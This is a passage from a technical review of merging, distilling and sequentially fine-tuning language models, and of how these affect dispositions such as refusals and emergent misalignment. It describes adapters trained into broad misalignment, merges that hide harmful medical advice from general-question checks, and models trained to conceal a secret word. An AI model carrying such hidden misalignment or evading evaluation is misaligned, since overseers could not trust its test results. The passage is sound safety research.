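Guessing among four grades would be right about 25% of the time, so the averaged model had effectively lost the ability to grade. The two weight changes were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.011, but the refusal change was four to five times as large in each layer. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the loss to this difference in size. When they cut the refusal data from 262,000 examples to 9,000, to match the grading data, the averaged model still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly, so the difference in size was probably not the only cause.

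The two trainings may also have taught incompatible responses to similar prompts. The model trained to grade refused almost no jailbreaks, probably because it replied with a grade. Joint training might have preserved both abilities by teaching one model which prompts to grade and which to refuse, but the study did not include a jointly trained model.

### Values in attention heads

If honesty and harmlessness use the same parts of a network, separate training runs for each are more likely to interfere with each other there. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, looked for such parts among attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They recorded each head's activations on examples that did or did not show a value, such as truthful and false answers, and trained a simple classifier on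 each head to tell the two apart. In Qwen3-8B, the classifiers were more than 80% accurate for fewer than 3% of heads when tested on honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness or coherence.

A head that carries information about a value may not affect behaviour, so the researchers also suppressed the 15% of heads with the highest accuracy for each value. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this lowered the share of honest answers from 61% to 14%, compared with 41% when they suppressed the same number of random heads. Helpful answers fell from 85% to 34%, compared with 77% for random heads. The effect was less specific for harmlessness. On one set of malicious instructions, harmless answers fell from 48% to 22%, but suppressing random heads lowered them to 28%.

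The heads for honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness overlapped substantially, and suppressing those for one value also damaged the other two. Ma and colleagues compared the directions that represent each value inside the heads that two values share. Most directions for harmlessness and honesty were roughly at right angles, but in a small subset of heads they were between 90° and 120° apart. At 120°, a push of length 1 toward honesty also moves the activations 0.5 away from harmlessness, because the cosine of 120° is −0.5. Pushing equally toward both values would therefore move the activations only half as far toward each as pushing toward that value alone. Harmlessness and helpfulness had more similar directions.

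When the researchers steered models toward all the values at once, most scores rose. In Qwen3-8B, however, honesty and helpfulness improved while the share of harmless answers fell from 66% to 60% on one dataset and from 70% to 66% on another. Each dataset had only 200 questions, so either fall could be due to chance, but both are consistent with a conflict between harmlessness and the other two values.

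Training separately could push the same head in opposing directions, while joint training could find a compromise in that head or use other heads. But Ma and colleagues studied existing models, not the changes that value training makes. They also reported that steering beat two methods that train for several values at once. In Llama-3.2-3B, 63% of answers were honest after steering, compared with 55% and 57% after training with the two methods. However, they limited both training methods to a one-step update that barely changed most scores, so this is a weak test of joint training.

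### Distilling several teachers into one model

Recent technical reports describe how developers distil several specialists into one student model. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer to a prompt, and the specialist responsible for that kind of prompt evaluates each token. A simple form of the training signal at token yₜ is

log π_T(yₜ) − log π_S(yₜ)

where π_T and π_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to that token. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60% and the student 20%, the signal is about +1.1 and training makes the token more likely. At 5% and 50%, the signal is about −2.3 and training makes it less likely.

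*Motif 3* (2026) combined seven specialists in this way. It used a general fine-tuned model as the student, sent each of the student's answers to the specialist for that domain, and trained the student only on the specialists' probabilities, with no separate reward for correct answers. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), MiMo-V2-Flash can add rewards for correct outcomes, and DeepSeek-V4 compares the student's and specialists' probabilities for every possible token instead of only the one the student wrote.

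Some of the specialists are trained for dispositions as well as skills. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists twelve specialists, including one for safety and one for abstention (withholding an answer). Its developers preferred distillation on the student's own answers to fine-tuning on answers written by the teachers. A student that sees only the teachers' answers never learns what to do after its own mistakes, and a model that has to work in every domain is especially likely to make mistakes.

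Merging can still provide a good starting point for further training. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) merges six specialists that handle images and text, then distils them into the merged model, concentrating on questions that the specialists can solve and the merged model cannot. The final model recovered 97.0% of the specialists' average gain, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. In a second test with five domains, the figures were 97.5% and 94.1%. As in any merge, the specialists must share a starting model. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), which combines five specialists, notes that this also gives them the same vocabulary, so a student model can imitate them token by token.

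These results show that one model can hold nearly everything several specialists learned, so the remaining losses in a simple merge are probably not due to a lack of capacity. But assigning each prompt to one teacher works best when each prompt belongs to one domain. A frightened user's question about medication, for example, calls for both warmth and caution. If the developer assigns it to the caution teacher, the student learns nothing about warmth from it.

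Using both teachers with equal weight would create the same problem as averaging two models. By the measure this kind of training uses, the student closest to both teachers gives each token a probability proportional to √(π_A π_B), where π_A and π_B are the teachers' probabilities. On the log-probability scale, this keeps half of each teacher's change. To keep both changes in full, the developer could instead use a target proportional to π_A π_B / π₀, where π₀ is the starting model's probability. This would make the changes in log-probability add by construction, but it could produce incoherent text if the two teachers would begin a sentence in different ways.

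### Bad lessons from four domains

The shared-character view most clearly predicts that harmful lessons will reinforce each other, because each is evidence of a bad character. Nadaf tested whether learning such lessons together has a larger effect than learning them separately and merging the results.

Nadaf trained a joint model, based on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on 230,447 tokens of bad examples from four domains. To make the merge, Nadaf trained a separate adapter on each domain's share of the data and added the four adapters together, so the joint model and the merge learned from the same total amount of data. Nadaf also trained a model on harmless examples from four domains to show how much of the effect came from the variety of the data.

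Nadaf mainly measured the log-probability that each model gave to a fixed set of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and also measured it for matching aligned answers. The table shows the average increase over the untrained model, in nats. The benign mixture's figure for aligned answers is derived from the differences Nadaf reports.

| Model | Misaligned answers | Aligned answers | Difference |
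|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training on bad data | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.3 |
| Merge of four bad adapters | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| Joint training on benign data | 115.2 | about 77 | about 38 |

Joint training raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than the merge did (95% interval 9.3 to 16.0) and 13.0 nats more than the benign mixture did (8.5 to 17.5). For a 100-token answer, 12.6 nats would make each token about 13% more probable on average. The 12.6-nat difference is about a tenth of the total increase and well below the threshold of about 44 nats that Nadaf had set beforehand for a large effect.

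The merge was needed as a control because the effect of training on a single domain levelled off very quickly. The sum of the four single-domain effects was higher than any one model could reach, so it would have been an unfair additive prediction. The merge scored lower than three of the four single-domain models, so the adapters lost much of their effect when they were added together. Joint training may have done better partly by avoiding this loss, which the interference view would also predict.

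The result reverses when the measure includes the aligned answers. Joint training raised their probability much more than merging did, so the difference between misaligned and aligned answers was 9.2 nats smaller in the joint model than in the merge. By this measure, the merge moved further toward misalignment. The comparison with the benign mixture did not reverse, but the gap shrank from 13.0 to 6.3 nats. Nadaf had chosen in advance to use the misaligned answers alone as the primary measure, but could not explain why training on bad examples also makes aligned answers more probable.

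The models' written answers do not settle the question. A judge rated 26.9% of the joint four-domain model's answers as misaligned, compared with 1.0% for the benign mixture, so bad content clearly mattered more than variety. But models trained on one bad domain averaged 15.4%, which was not significantly different from the four-domain model (p = 0.15), and a model trained on only code and finance reached 41.0%, more than the four-domain model. The two-domain models ranked differently on log-probabilities. Joint training on finance and sports beat the corresponding merge by 6.0 nats, while the pairs that included code showed no advantage.

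A more informative test would also compare a merge of four benign adapters with joint training on the same benign data. If joint training still beat the merge by about 12 nats, the advantage would reflect a general loss from adding adapters together and have little to do with bad character. If the two matched, the evidence that bad lessons reinforce each other during training would be much stronger.

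### An ability that appeared only after joint training

Joint training had a clearer advantage in an experiment on activation oracles, which are adapters that let a language model read another model's activations and answer questions about them. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) used one oracle trained to classify activations, one trained to answer questions about system prompts, and one trained on both tasks. The experiment then tested an ability that the training hadn't targeted, which was recovering a secret word that another model had learned to hide.

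On Qwen3-8B, neither single-task oracle found more than 9.5% of the secret words, while the jointly trained oracle found 23.7%. Merging the two single-task oracles produced oracles that found between 6.2% and 12.6%, across all the methods and coefficients tested. The best merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's performance at classifying activations, which was the training task, but only 53% of its performance at finding secret words.

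Zhou and Rodolà explain the gap by showing that the best weighted combination of the two separate weight changes could reproduce only 37% of the squared norm of the joint change. The three-weight example shows how this can happen, but the 37% figure needs a control because two runs of the same training can also produce very different weight changes, as they did in the 134-adapter project when the random starting values varied. A second joint run with a new random seed would show how much of the mismatch comes from training both tasks together.

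The behavioural gap does not depend on that calculation. It is good evidence that joint training can produce an ability that merging cannot. But finding a hidden word is a skill, so the result may be only weak evidence about dispositions such as warmth or caution.

### Merging a misaligned model with aligned ones

Merging can dilute a harmful disposition or spread it to the combined model. Zhou and Rodolà tested both possibilities with adapters that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical or risky financial advice. They combined a misaligned adapter with another adapter, using weights that added up to 1. The table shows how much broad misalignment remained. When both adapters were misaligned, 100% means the weighted average of their separate rates.

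| Partner's share of the merge | Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | Qwen2.5-14B, benign partner | Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | Llama-3.1-8B, benign partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 0% |

Merging a misaligned adapter equally with a benign one almost eliminated broad misalignment, while merging two different misaligned adapters equally kept nearly all of it. This looks like a strong interaction, since a misaligned adapter at half weight had almost no effect when the other half was benign.

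We would expect this pattern if both adapters push the model in the same direction and their effects add in log-odds. Suppose a model's log-odds of a misaligned answer start at −7, and either adapter adds 6 at full strength and 3 at half strength. The model is then misaligned 0.1% of the time with no adapter, 1.8% with one adapter at half strength, and 27% with either both at half strength or one at full strength. Adding the percentages would predict only about 3.5% for the two half-strength adapters. The result therefore supports the shared-character view's prediction that the two bad lessons have a common component, and explaining it doesn't require any interaction on the log-odds scale.

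The misaligned adapter's loss of strength also seems to explain most of the dilution. Zhou and Rodolà deleted random entries from a misaligned adapter without merging it with anything. Deleting half of them left 1% of the broad misalignment in both models, almost the same as merging with an equal share of a benign adapter. So in most cases the benign adapter may do little to oppose misalignment beyond taking up half of the average. Adding a benign adapter while keeping the misaligned one at full strength probably would not give the same protection.

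Some benign adapters have a larger effect. The researchers had matched the benign adapters to the misaligned ones in size so that both would have a measurable effect. When they left the sizes unmatched, giving one strongly aligned adapter a 10% share of the merge removed the misalignment entirely.

Merging can also hide harmful behaviour, because it usually reduced broad misalignment more than the harmful behaviour an adapter had learned directly, such as giving bad medical advice. When the bad-medical adapter for Qwen was merged with 40% of a benign one, it kept 37% of its harmful behaviour on medical questions but only 10% on general questions. Across four misaligned adapters and seven proportions, the merged model retained significantly more of the directly learned behaviour than of the broad misalignment in 22 of 28 cases, and significantly less in none. A developer who checked only general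 questions could conclude that a merged model was safe when it still gave dangerous medical advice.

The line that Mukherjee and colleagues found between bad behaviour on training subjects and on other subjects would also produce the faster decline on general questions, so the decline does not need a separate mechanism for broad misalignment. In the earlier illustration of that line, a fall from 90% to 50% on the training subject goes with a fall from about 22% to 4% on other subjects. The model would keep more than half of the narrow behaviour but only about a sixth of the broad behaviour, even if the same change in the model caused both.

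Merging can dilute good dispositions in the same way. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B back toward their base models, which had not learned to behave as assistants. Scores for avoiding toxic text fell close to the base models' scores, between about 43% and 60%. Scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%. The paper argues that such a merge is inherently at least as safe as the base model. Its measurements are consistent with that, but merging does not guarantee it, because a merged model's behaviour need not stay between those of the two original models.

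## Does the order of training change the result?

A developer who merges two adapters by adding them gets the same weights in either order. With sequential training, the result can depend on the order, because the second stage starts from a model that the first stage has already changed. Comparing "A then B" with "B then A" therefore tests additivity directly, since both orders should end at the same score if the effects add.

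Comparing the two training orders also avoids having to choose a scale. If effects add, whether in percentages or log-odds, both orders should give the same result, so a real difference between them rules out additivity on every scale. The difference also sets a minimum size for the interaction. If the two orders end 10 points apart, at least one must be at least 5 points from the additive prediction, whatever that prediction is.

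### Why the second stage depends on the first

Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two training losses at the starting weights θ₀, and let H_A and H_B be the matrices of their second derivatives. (Earlier, g and H described a score of the model's behaviour. Here they describe the losses.) One small training step on A, with step size η, gives

θ_A = θ₀ − ηg_A

The gradient for B at these new weights is no longer g_B. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) splits it into two parts:

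gradient of B after A ≈ g_B − ηH_B g_A

The first part is what B's data would have produced without A. The second part depends on how A's step changed the slope of B's loss. Taking the second step in each order gives

θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A
θ_BA ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B

The terms that the two lines share are exactly what a developer would get by taking each step separately from θ₀ and merging. Subtracting one line from the other leaves

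θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Sweeney (2026) proves in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* that the error in this formula is of order η³, so halving the step size should cut the difference to about a quarter. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) measured order effects in seven models over a range of step sizes and found that the effects followed the formula closely.

A model with a single weight shows what happens over longer training. Suppose the weight starts at 0, each loss is half the squared distance between the weight and that loss's best value, and each stage takes 20 steps with a learning rate of η = 0.1.

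| Final weight | A's best value is 1, B's is −1 | Both best values are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| B alone | −0.88 | 0.88 |
| Sum of the separate changes | 0 | 1.76 |
| A then B | −0.77 | 0.99 |
| B then A | 0.77 | 0.99 |

When the two trainings conflict, the later one mostly determines the model's behavior. When they agree, order makes no difference, but the combined effect is still far from the sum of their separate effects because the first stage already produces most of the change the second would have made. So although an order effect is evidence against additivity, we can't infer additivity from the lack of one.

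The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers use optimisers such as AdamW, which keep running averages of past gradients. In *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026), Sweeney shows that this memory can make order effects proportional to η instead of η². With ordinary momentum, the optimiser applies each gradient gradually over the following steps, so the last gradients before a measurement have not yet taken full effect. At a typical decay rate of 0.9, the missing movement adds up to about nine gradients' worth, which is a large share of a 16-step run but under 1% of a 1,000-step stage.

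Even the order of examples within one dataset adds noise. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 random shuffles of each. At the highest learning rate, comparing one run from each mixture would have ranked the two mixtures incorrectly about 44% of the time. This is an extreme case because the difference between the mixtures was tiny, but detecting small order effects also requires repeated runs.

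### Three tasks in six orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, ran the most complete test of how training order affects a disposition. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks unrelated to safety (completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions) in all six possible orders. At each stage they trained a new LoRA adapter on 5,000 examples and merged it into the weights before the next stage. After each stage, they sent the model 240 harmful requests and used a classifier to count how often it complied. Before any fine-tuning, Llama complied with 5.8% of the requests and Mistral with 52.1%.

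| Order of tasks | Llama after first | Llama after second | Llama after third | Mistral after third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, questions | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% | 76.2% |
| Summaries, code, questions | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% | 74.6% |
| Code, questions, summaries | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% | 73.8% |
| Questions, code, summaries | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% | 62.5% |
| Summaries, questions, code | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% | 67.1% |
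| Questions, summaries, code | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% | 57.9% |

After training on the same three datasets in different orders, Llama complied with between 19.6% and 52.1% of harmful requests. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. With 240 requests, each rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the first order with three random seeds, the final rates had a standard deviation of 2.5 points on Llama and 1.3 on Mistral.

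The question-answering task raised Llama's rate by 4.6 points when it came first and by between 4.2 and 21.7 points when it came later. In log-odds, the increase was 0.63 at the start and between 0.19 and 0.91 later, so the task's effect on the original model was not unusual. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado draw attention to the rate after this task, which was 10.4% when the task came first and 47.7% on average when it came last. That gap is weaker evidence of an order effect than it looks, because a model that reaches this task last has already trained on the other two.

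The code task is better evidence against additivity. It raised Llama's rate from 5.8% to 30.4% when it came first, but lowered the rate from 38.8% to 24.6% when it came last, after summarisation and question answering. A change that raises one model's score and lowers another's is not additive on any scale. Code training left Llama's rate between 20% and 30% wherever it came in the sequence, and summarisation left it between 22% and 34%. Both tasks acted more like partial resets, each to its own level, than like additions. Question answering had no such level, and the rate after it ranged from 10% to 52%.

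Order had much less effect on the skills the training targeted. Scores on the two tasks not trained last fell an average of only 2.3 points from their peak. A developer who checked only those scores could have concluded that order did not matter.

### Safety training first or last

In an earlier experiment, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024, *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on one safety task and one capability task, in both orders, for nine pairs of tasks. Each stage lasted 100 steps and used 2,261 examples, and the results are averages over three seeds. The first number in each cell below is how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on the safety task when that task came first, and the second is the loss on the capability task when that came first.

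| Safety task | Science questions (ARC) | Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | Yes-or-no common sense (CommonsenseQA 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling toxic statements (ToxiGen) | 6.9 / 0.1 | 4.0 / −0.1 | 38.1 / 9.3 |
| Questions that test social bias (BBQ) | 43.5 / 1.0 | 46.9 / 16.9 | 13.5 / 7.4 |
| Replying well to criticism (SaFeRDialogues) | 3.2 / 0.4 | 0.8 / 0.0 | 4.4 / −1.0 |

The model lost 17.9 points on average when the safety task came first and 3.8 when the capability task came first. With BBQ and science questions, the order barely changed final science accuracy, which was 76.2% with science first and 77.6% with science last. BBQ accuracy was 97.7% when BBQ came last but only 54.6% when it came first.

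Ung and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the shape of each task's loss. Training on A ends near a minimum, where the gradient is close to zero. If training on B then moves the weights by Δ, the loss on A rises by about

½ΔᵀH_AΔ ≤ ½ρ‖Δ‖²

where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of H_A and measures how sharply the loss curves in its steepest direction. If one task's minimum is ten times as sharp as another's, the same movement can cost up to ten times as much. The toxicity and bias tasks had much sharper minima than the capability tasks did, while SaFeRDialogues, which the model forgot least, did not. Across the six tasks, sharpness accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting. Six points are few, though, and other differences between the tasks could produce the same pattern.

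One such difference is the answer format. ToxiGen and BBQ required a fixed label or letter, and learning another fixed format may have displaced the first. SaFeRDialogues required ordinary conversational replies. Two of the three safety tasks are therefore closer to classification skills than to a disposition such as caution. The model also forgot more about toxic statements aimed at Muslims than about those aimed at any other group after each of the three capability tasks.

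### Caution and financial warnings in Korean

Han compared two orders of training for behaviour that a deployed assistant would need. Both orders started from the style-trained Korean model and added the same two stages. The stage Han calls safety used preference training to make the model answer "unknown" more often to the unanswerable questions about social groups. The stage Han calls compliance fine-tuned the model on investment answers that contained the expected warnings.

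| Training after the style stage | Answered "unknown" | Stereotyped answers | Expected warnings given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.10% | 17.16% | 6.1% |
| Safety | 92.80% | 6.70% | not measured |
| Compliance | 87.82% | 10.71% | 94.5% |
| Safety, then compliance | 91.79% | 7.56% | 95.6% |
| Compliance, then safety | 96.98% | 2.73% | 89.3% |

Each final model did better on the behaviour it was trained on last. But both models kept most of each behaviour, so neither lost nearly as much as the worst cases in the chained-tuning experiments.

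Adding percentages predicts that 100.5% of answers will be "unknown", which is impossible. Adding log-odds predicts 95.8%. Training for safety last did slightly better than the log-odds prediction, and training for compliance last did clearly worse. This is because compliance training raised the share of "unknown" answers by 7.7 points in the style-trained model, but lowered it by about 1 point after safety training, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

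Han trained only one model in each order, and the two differed by 4.83 points in stereotyped answers. To judge whether that was large, Han retrained the safety stage with two more seeds. Scores across the three seeds spanned 1.5 to 1.9 points, depending on how unreadable answers were counted, so the gap between the orders is 2.5 to 3.2 times the spread between seeds. But three seeds give only a rough estimate of random variation, and if both orders vary equally, a gap of this size is roughly at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Han therefore concludes that the two models clearly differ, but not that order caused the difference. The figures for warnings are also uncertain because, as noted earlier, it is unclear which model produced the investment answers.

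### Two safeguards that do not add

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested two ways to stop later training from weakening refusals. Both mix 500 safety examples into the data for every stage: 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless requests that look harmful. With replayed answers, the model trains on written replies that refuse the harmful requests and help with the harmless ones. With distillation, it learns to match the probabilities the original model gave to the tokens of those replies. The table shows the final rate of compliance with harmful requests, averaged over three task orders.

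| Safeguard | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 69.6% | 38.3% |
| Replayed answers only | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Distillation only | 46.7% | 4.9% |
| Both, if percentages add | −21.9% | −32.2% |
| Both, if log-odds add | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Both, as measured | 7.1% | 1.4% |

Adding percentages predicts negative rates, so that prediction may fail only because rates can't go below zero. Log-odds have no such limit, yet on Mistral the measured rate is still about 18 times what adding log-odds predicts. Llama's result is less secure because its 1.4% is only about 10 answers out of 720, and a classifier that mislabelled 1% of answers could account for about seven of them.

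The effects of the two safeguards on Mistral don't add on any other scale either, because distillation lowered the rate of compliance with harmful requests by 23 points when used alone but raised it by 6 points when combined with replayed answers. The original Mistral complied with 52.1% of harmful requests, and distillation trains the model to stay close to the original. It therefore reduces harmful compliance in a model that has become more compliant than the original and increases it in one that has become much less compliant. The combination may still be worth using, since Mistral refused 66.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful with replayed answers alone, compared with 60.5% with both safeguards and 13.0% for the original model.

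The effects of the two safeguards were not additive because of the kind of training objective. When an objective pulls a model toward a fixed target, its effect depends on which side of the target the model starts on. Merging and the order of stages were not the cause, since both safeguards acted during the same training.

### Supervised training, reinforcement learning and distillation

Distillation has a similar effect on skills. *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the stages used to train Qwen3-4B-Base, with Qwen3-14B as its teacher, and measured average accuracy on seven mathematics and science tests. The teacher scored 42.1%. Reinforcement learning brought the student to 38.5%, but distillation from the teacher then lowered it to 28.4%. Accuracy fell even though the student's token probabilities moved closer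 to the teacher's throughout distillation, as the training intended.

Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave a final accuracy of 38.5% to 43.1%, depending on when the researchers switched. The preparatory and final stages generally used different mathematics problems, so more than the order changed, but the gap of at least 10 points is large. The choice of first stage mattered too. Students that began with supervised fine-tuning started reinforcement learning at about the same accuracy as the distilled students but finished at only 33.4% to 36.8%, so models with similar scores can respond differently to the same further training.

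Two preparatory steps each improved distillation, but together they improved it by less than the sum of their separate gains. With distillation alone, the student reached 29.2%. A brief stage of supervised fine-tuning for the student beforehand raised this to 35.3%, and training the teacher with reinforcement learning instead raised it to 42.2%. With both, the student reached 43.8%, below the 48.3% expected from adding the gains in percentage points and the 49% expected from adding them in log-odds.

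A later training stage can also restore an ability that an earlier stage seemed to have destroyed. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, then web search, then customer service for online shops, and finally instruction following. Accuracy on one set of search questions was 45.2% after the search stage and fell to 14.6% after customer service. It then rose to 33.5% after the last stage, which included no search training, so the model must have kept much of its search ability while failing to use it. Mathematics recovered less, from 6.0% to 10.2%, compared with a peak of 25.8%. The researchers tested only this order, so the experiment shows how stages affect one another but not whether another order would have worked better.

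### Faster relearning

Dispositions can leave a similar hidden trace. Ung and colleagues found that after training on a capability task had erased what a model learned from a safety task, retraining on 5% of the safety data (about 113 examples) nearly restored the original score. This result alone doesn't prove that a trace remained, because 113 examples might have taught almost as much to a model with no earlier safety training.

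Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested whether training leaves a trace after it is reversed. They trained a disposition into three base models, trained against it, and then returned to the original data. To make the comparison fair, they began the last stage from checkpoints whose scores had returned to roughly their level before the first stage. Models that had trained for longer in the first stage learned faster in the last one. The researchers call this rehearsal priming and found it for safe answers, emergent misalignment, and positive and negative sentiment in film reviews.

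Models with scores near zero can still differ greatly in log-odds, so the models that relearned misalignment faster might only have started closer to it. This objection applies less to the sentiment results, because the researchers moved the models in both directions from the same starting level, which therefore cannot have been at the end of the scale.

Huang and colleagues explain both the reversal and the faster relearning with one formula. For each position in an answer, let p be the probability that the finished answer will show the disposition. In their approximation, a training step changes the overall score by a sum of terms proportional to

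p(1 − p) × (driving force + rebound force)

The factor p(1 − p) is the slope of a probability against its log-odds, so the same driving force changes the score most when p is near one half. The driving force depends on how much more closely the new data match the answers the model would give if it showed the disposition than the answers it would give if it did not. First-stage training changes both kinds of answer, and the researchers propose that this change outlasts the visible behaviour and strengthens the driving force when the model is trained on the original data again.

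The rebound force opposes the current disposition and grows when the model's answers are very uniform. The researchers checked this by training for safety on four datasets, whose refusals ranged from one fixed wording to many styles. Models trained on the more uniform refusals lost their safety faster, even when the next training stage used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. But the researchers could not measure either force directly in a large model, so their experiments support the predicted directions of change, not the formula itself. They also tested only supervised fine-tuning on limited data.

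Models also relearn harmful dispositions faster. A model that had been misaligned and then corrected became misaligned again more quickly than it had the first time. Two models could therefore pass the same safety test, but the one that had previously been misaligned would need less training on bad data before it failed.

### When order matters little

The derivation suggests several ways to reduce order effects, and the simplest is to lower the learning rate. Ung and colleagues found less forgetting when the second stage used a lower rate, though a low rate can also leave the second task poorly learned.

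Some pairs of tasks hardly conflict. When Ung and colleagues trained a model on both replies to criticism and CommonsenseQA, it lost less than one point on either task, whichever came first.

Repeating earlier lessons during later stages also helps. With both of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's safeguards, Mistral complied with between 6.2% and 8.8% of harmful requests across all six orders, compared with 57.9% to 76.2% without them. Llama's range shrank to between 0.8% and 2.1%, but those percentages represent two and five answers, too few to tell whether order still affects the log-odds. Mistral's refusals of harmless requests that looked harmful varied more, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across the six orders. Repeating one order with three seeds gave a standard deviation of 3.8 points, so most of that variation may be unrelated to order.

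A developer who has both datasets can also alternate between them in short blocks. To leading order, splitting each stage into n blocks divides the order effect by n. In the one-weight example with conflicting losses, 20 steps of A followed by 20 of B ended 1.54 away from where the reverse order ended. Alternating every two steps, with the same total amount of training, reduced the gap to 0.21. As the blocks get shorter, alternation approaches joint training, which has no stage order.

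## Can the combined result be forecast from the parts?

A combined result can be predictable without being additive. Researchers have proposed measurements at every stage, from the training data to the finished adapters, that might forecast the result, but they have tried few of them on combinations. Even a weak forecast can help a developer decide which combinations to test first.

### Screening the training data

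A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait, such as sycophancy, and when it does not. To screen a dataset, a developer compares each training answer with the answer that the untrained model gives to the same prompt:

projection difference = average of v · (a(training answer) − a(model's own answer))

Here v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1, and a is the activations averaged over an answer. A large positive value means training should push the model toward the trait.

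When models were fine-tuned on a range of datasets, one at a time, the projection difference predicted which datasets would make a model malicious, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts. It was also used to screen about a million real conversations. Models trained on the highest-scoring conversations showed more of the trait being screened for than models trained on random ones, even after a language model had filtered out the examples that openly showed it. The method can therefore find examples that an ordinary filter misses. It can also fail, since persona vectors did not distinguish the two versions of false facts that, as described earlier, caused different amounts of misalignment.

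The 134-adapter project tried a score based on gradients. Let u be a direction in weight space, such as the adapter for one trait. The score of a training answer y to a prompt q is

uᵀ∇log p(y | q)

which measures how fast the answer becomes more probable as the weights move along u. Training on the answer moves the weights along its gradient, so a high score means that the example pushes the model toward the trait. According to *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space*, the researchers scored 40 preference pairs from each trait's data against all 134 adapters. Every trait's data scored highest with its own adapter. When the best match was set aside, the next one shared the trait's Big Five factor and its high or low end 42% of the time, compared with 12% by chance.

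The perfect score is more a check on the method than a forecast, because each adapter had already trained on the data it matched. Personality in weight space also reports a small forward test, in *Scoring training data*. The researchers searched for data that pointed toward each of three directions and trained a new adapter on each selection. All three adapters landed closest to their intended directions, which would happen about 4% of the time by chance. The training lasted only 16 steps, and the researchers measured where the adapters landed in weight space, not how the models behaved.

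With either score, a dataset that is half warmth examples and half caution examples gets the average of the two halves' scores. A developer who relied on either score would therefore always forecast an additive result from joint training and could not foresee an interaction.

### The untrained model and the first training step

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's activations before fine-tuning predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards. They recorded the activations on each question without an answer and fitted a regression to the fine-tuned model's alignment scores. On questions left out of the fit, the regression explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. But fitting it requires scores from the fine-tuned model on the other questions, so the method can extend a test to new questions but cannot replace it. Different training data also produced different patterns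 of bad answers, so a developer would probably have to refit the regression for a merged model.

Prompting can roughly predict where a trait's adapter will fall on a map of trained adapters. The 134-adapter project gave the unmodified model each trait's written description as a system prompt and recorded the change in its activations. The researchers then rotated and scaled the resulting map of prompted traits to fit their map of the trained adapters. The fitted map explained 74% of the variance in the adapters' positions, compared with 4% when they shuffled the traits. The same descriptions had guided the adapters' training data, so the agreement might be lower with independently written descriptions.

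The two maps agreed on single traits but not in the project's one attempt to carry a combination from one map to the other. The researchers had found a direction, made from a weighted mixture of adapters, that was at least 54.8° from every trait adapter, and they first took it for an unnamed disposition. The same mixture of prompted activations was 47.8° from its nearest trait, almost the same as when they shuffled the mixture's weights (47.7°). When they steered the model along the direction, the map correctly predicted the sign of the change for three of the five judged traits, no better than it did for a random direction.

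Nadaf tried to forecast the course of training from its first step. For each of 75 test prompts, Nadaf had one misaligned and one aligned answer, and used the difference between their log-probabilities as the margin. The forecast for prompt i and dataset D is

R = ⟨∇Mᵢ, −sign(∇L_D)⟩

where Mᵢ is the margin, L_D is the training loss, and −sign(∇L_D) is the first step of the Adam optimiser. A positive value means that the step makes the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one. Across prompts, this reading correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the margin later moved, up to step 375.

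The correlation is of little help in identifying harmful data. Readings for insecure code and for its educational version correlated at 0.99 across prompts, and the average difference between them was only about 7% of their common level. On a version of the score that ignores gradient size, ordinary chat data scored 0.0233, insecure code 0.0192, and a control that broke the link between the coding prompts and their answers 0.0316. A developer who used the reading to screen datasets would have rejected the chat data before the insecure code. The reading is more useful for finding prompts whose answers training is likely to change, which are good prompts to include when testing a combined model. Nadaf tried the reading only on single fine-tuning runs.

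### Comparing finished adapters

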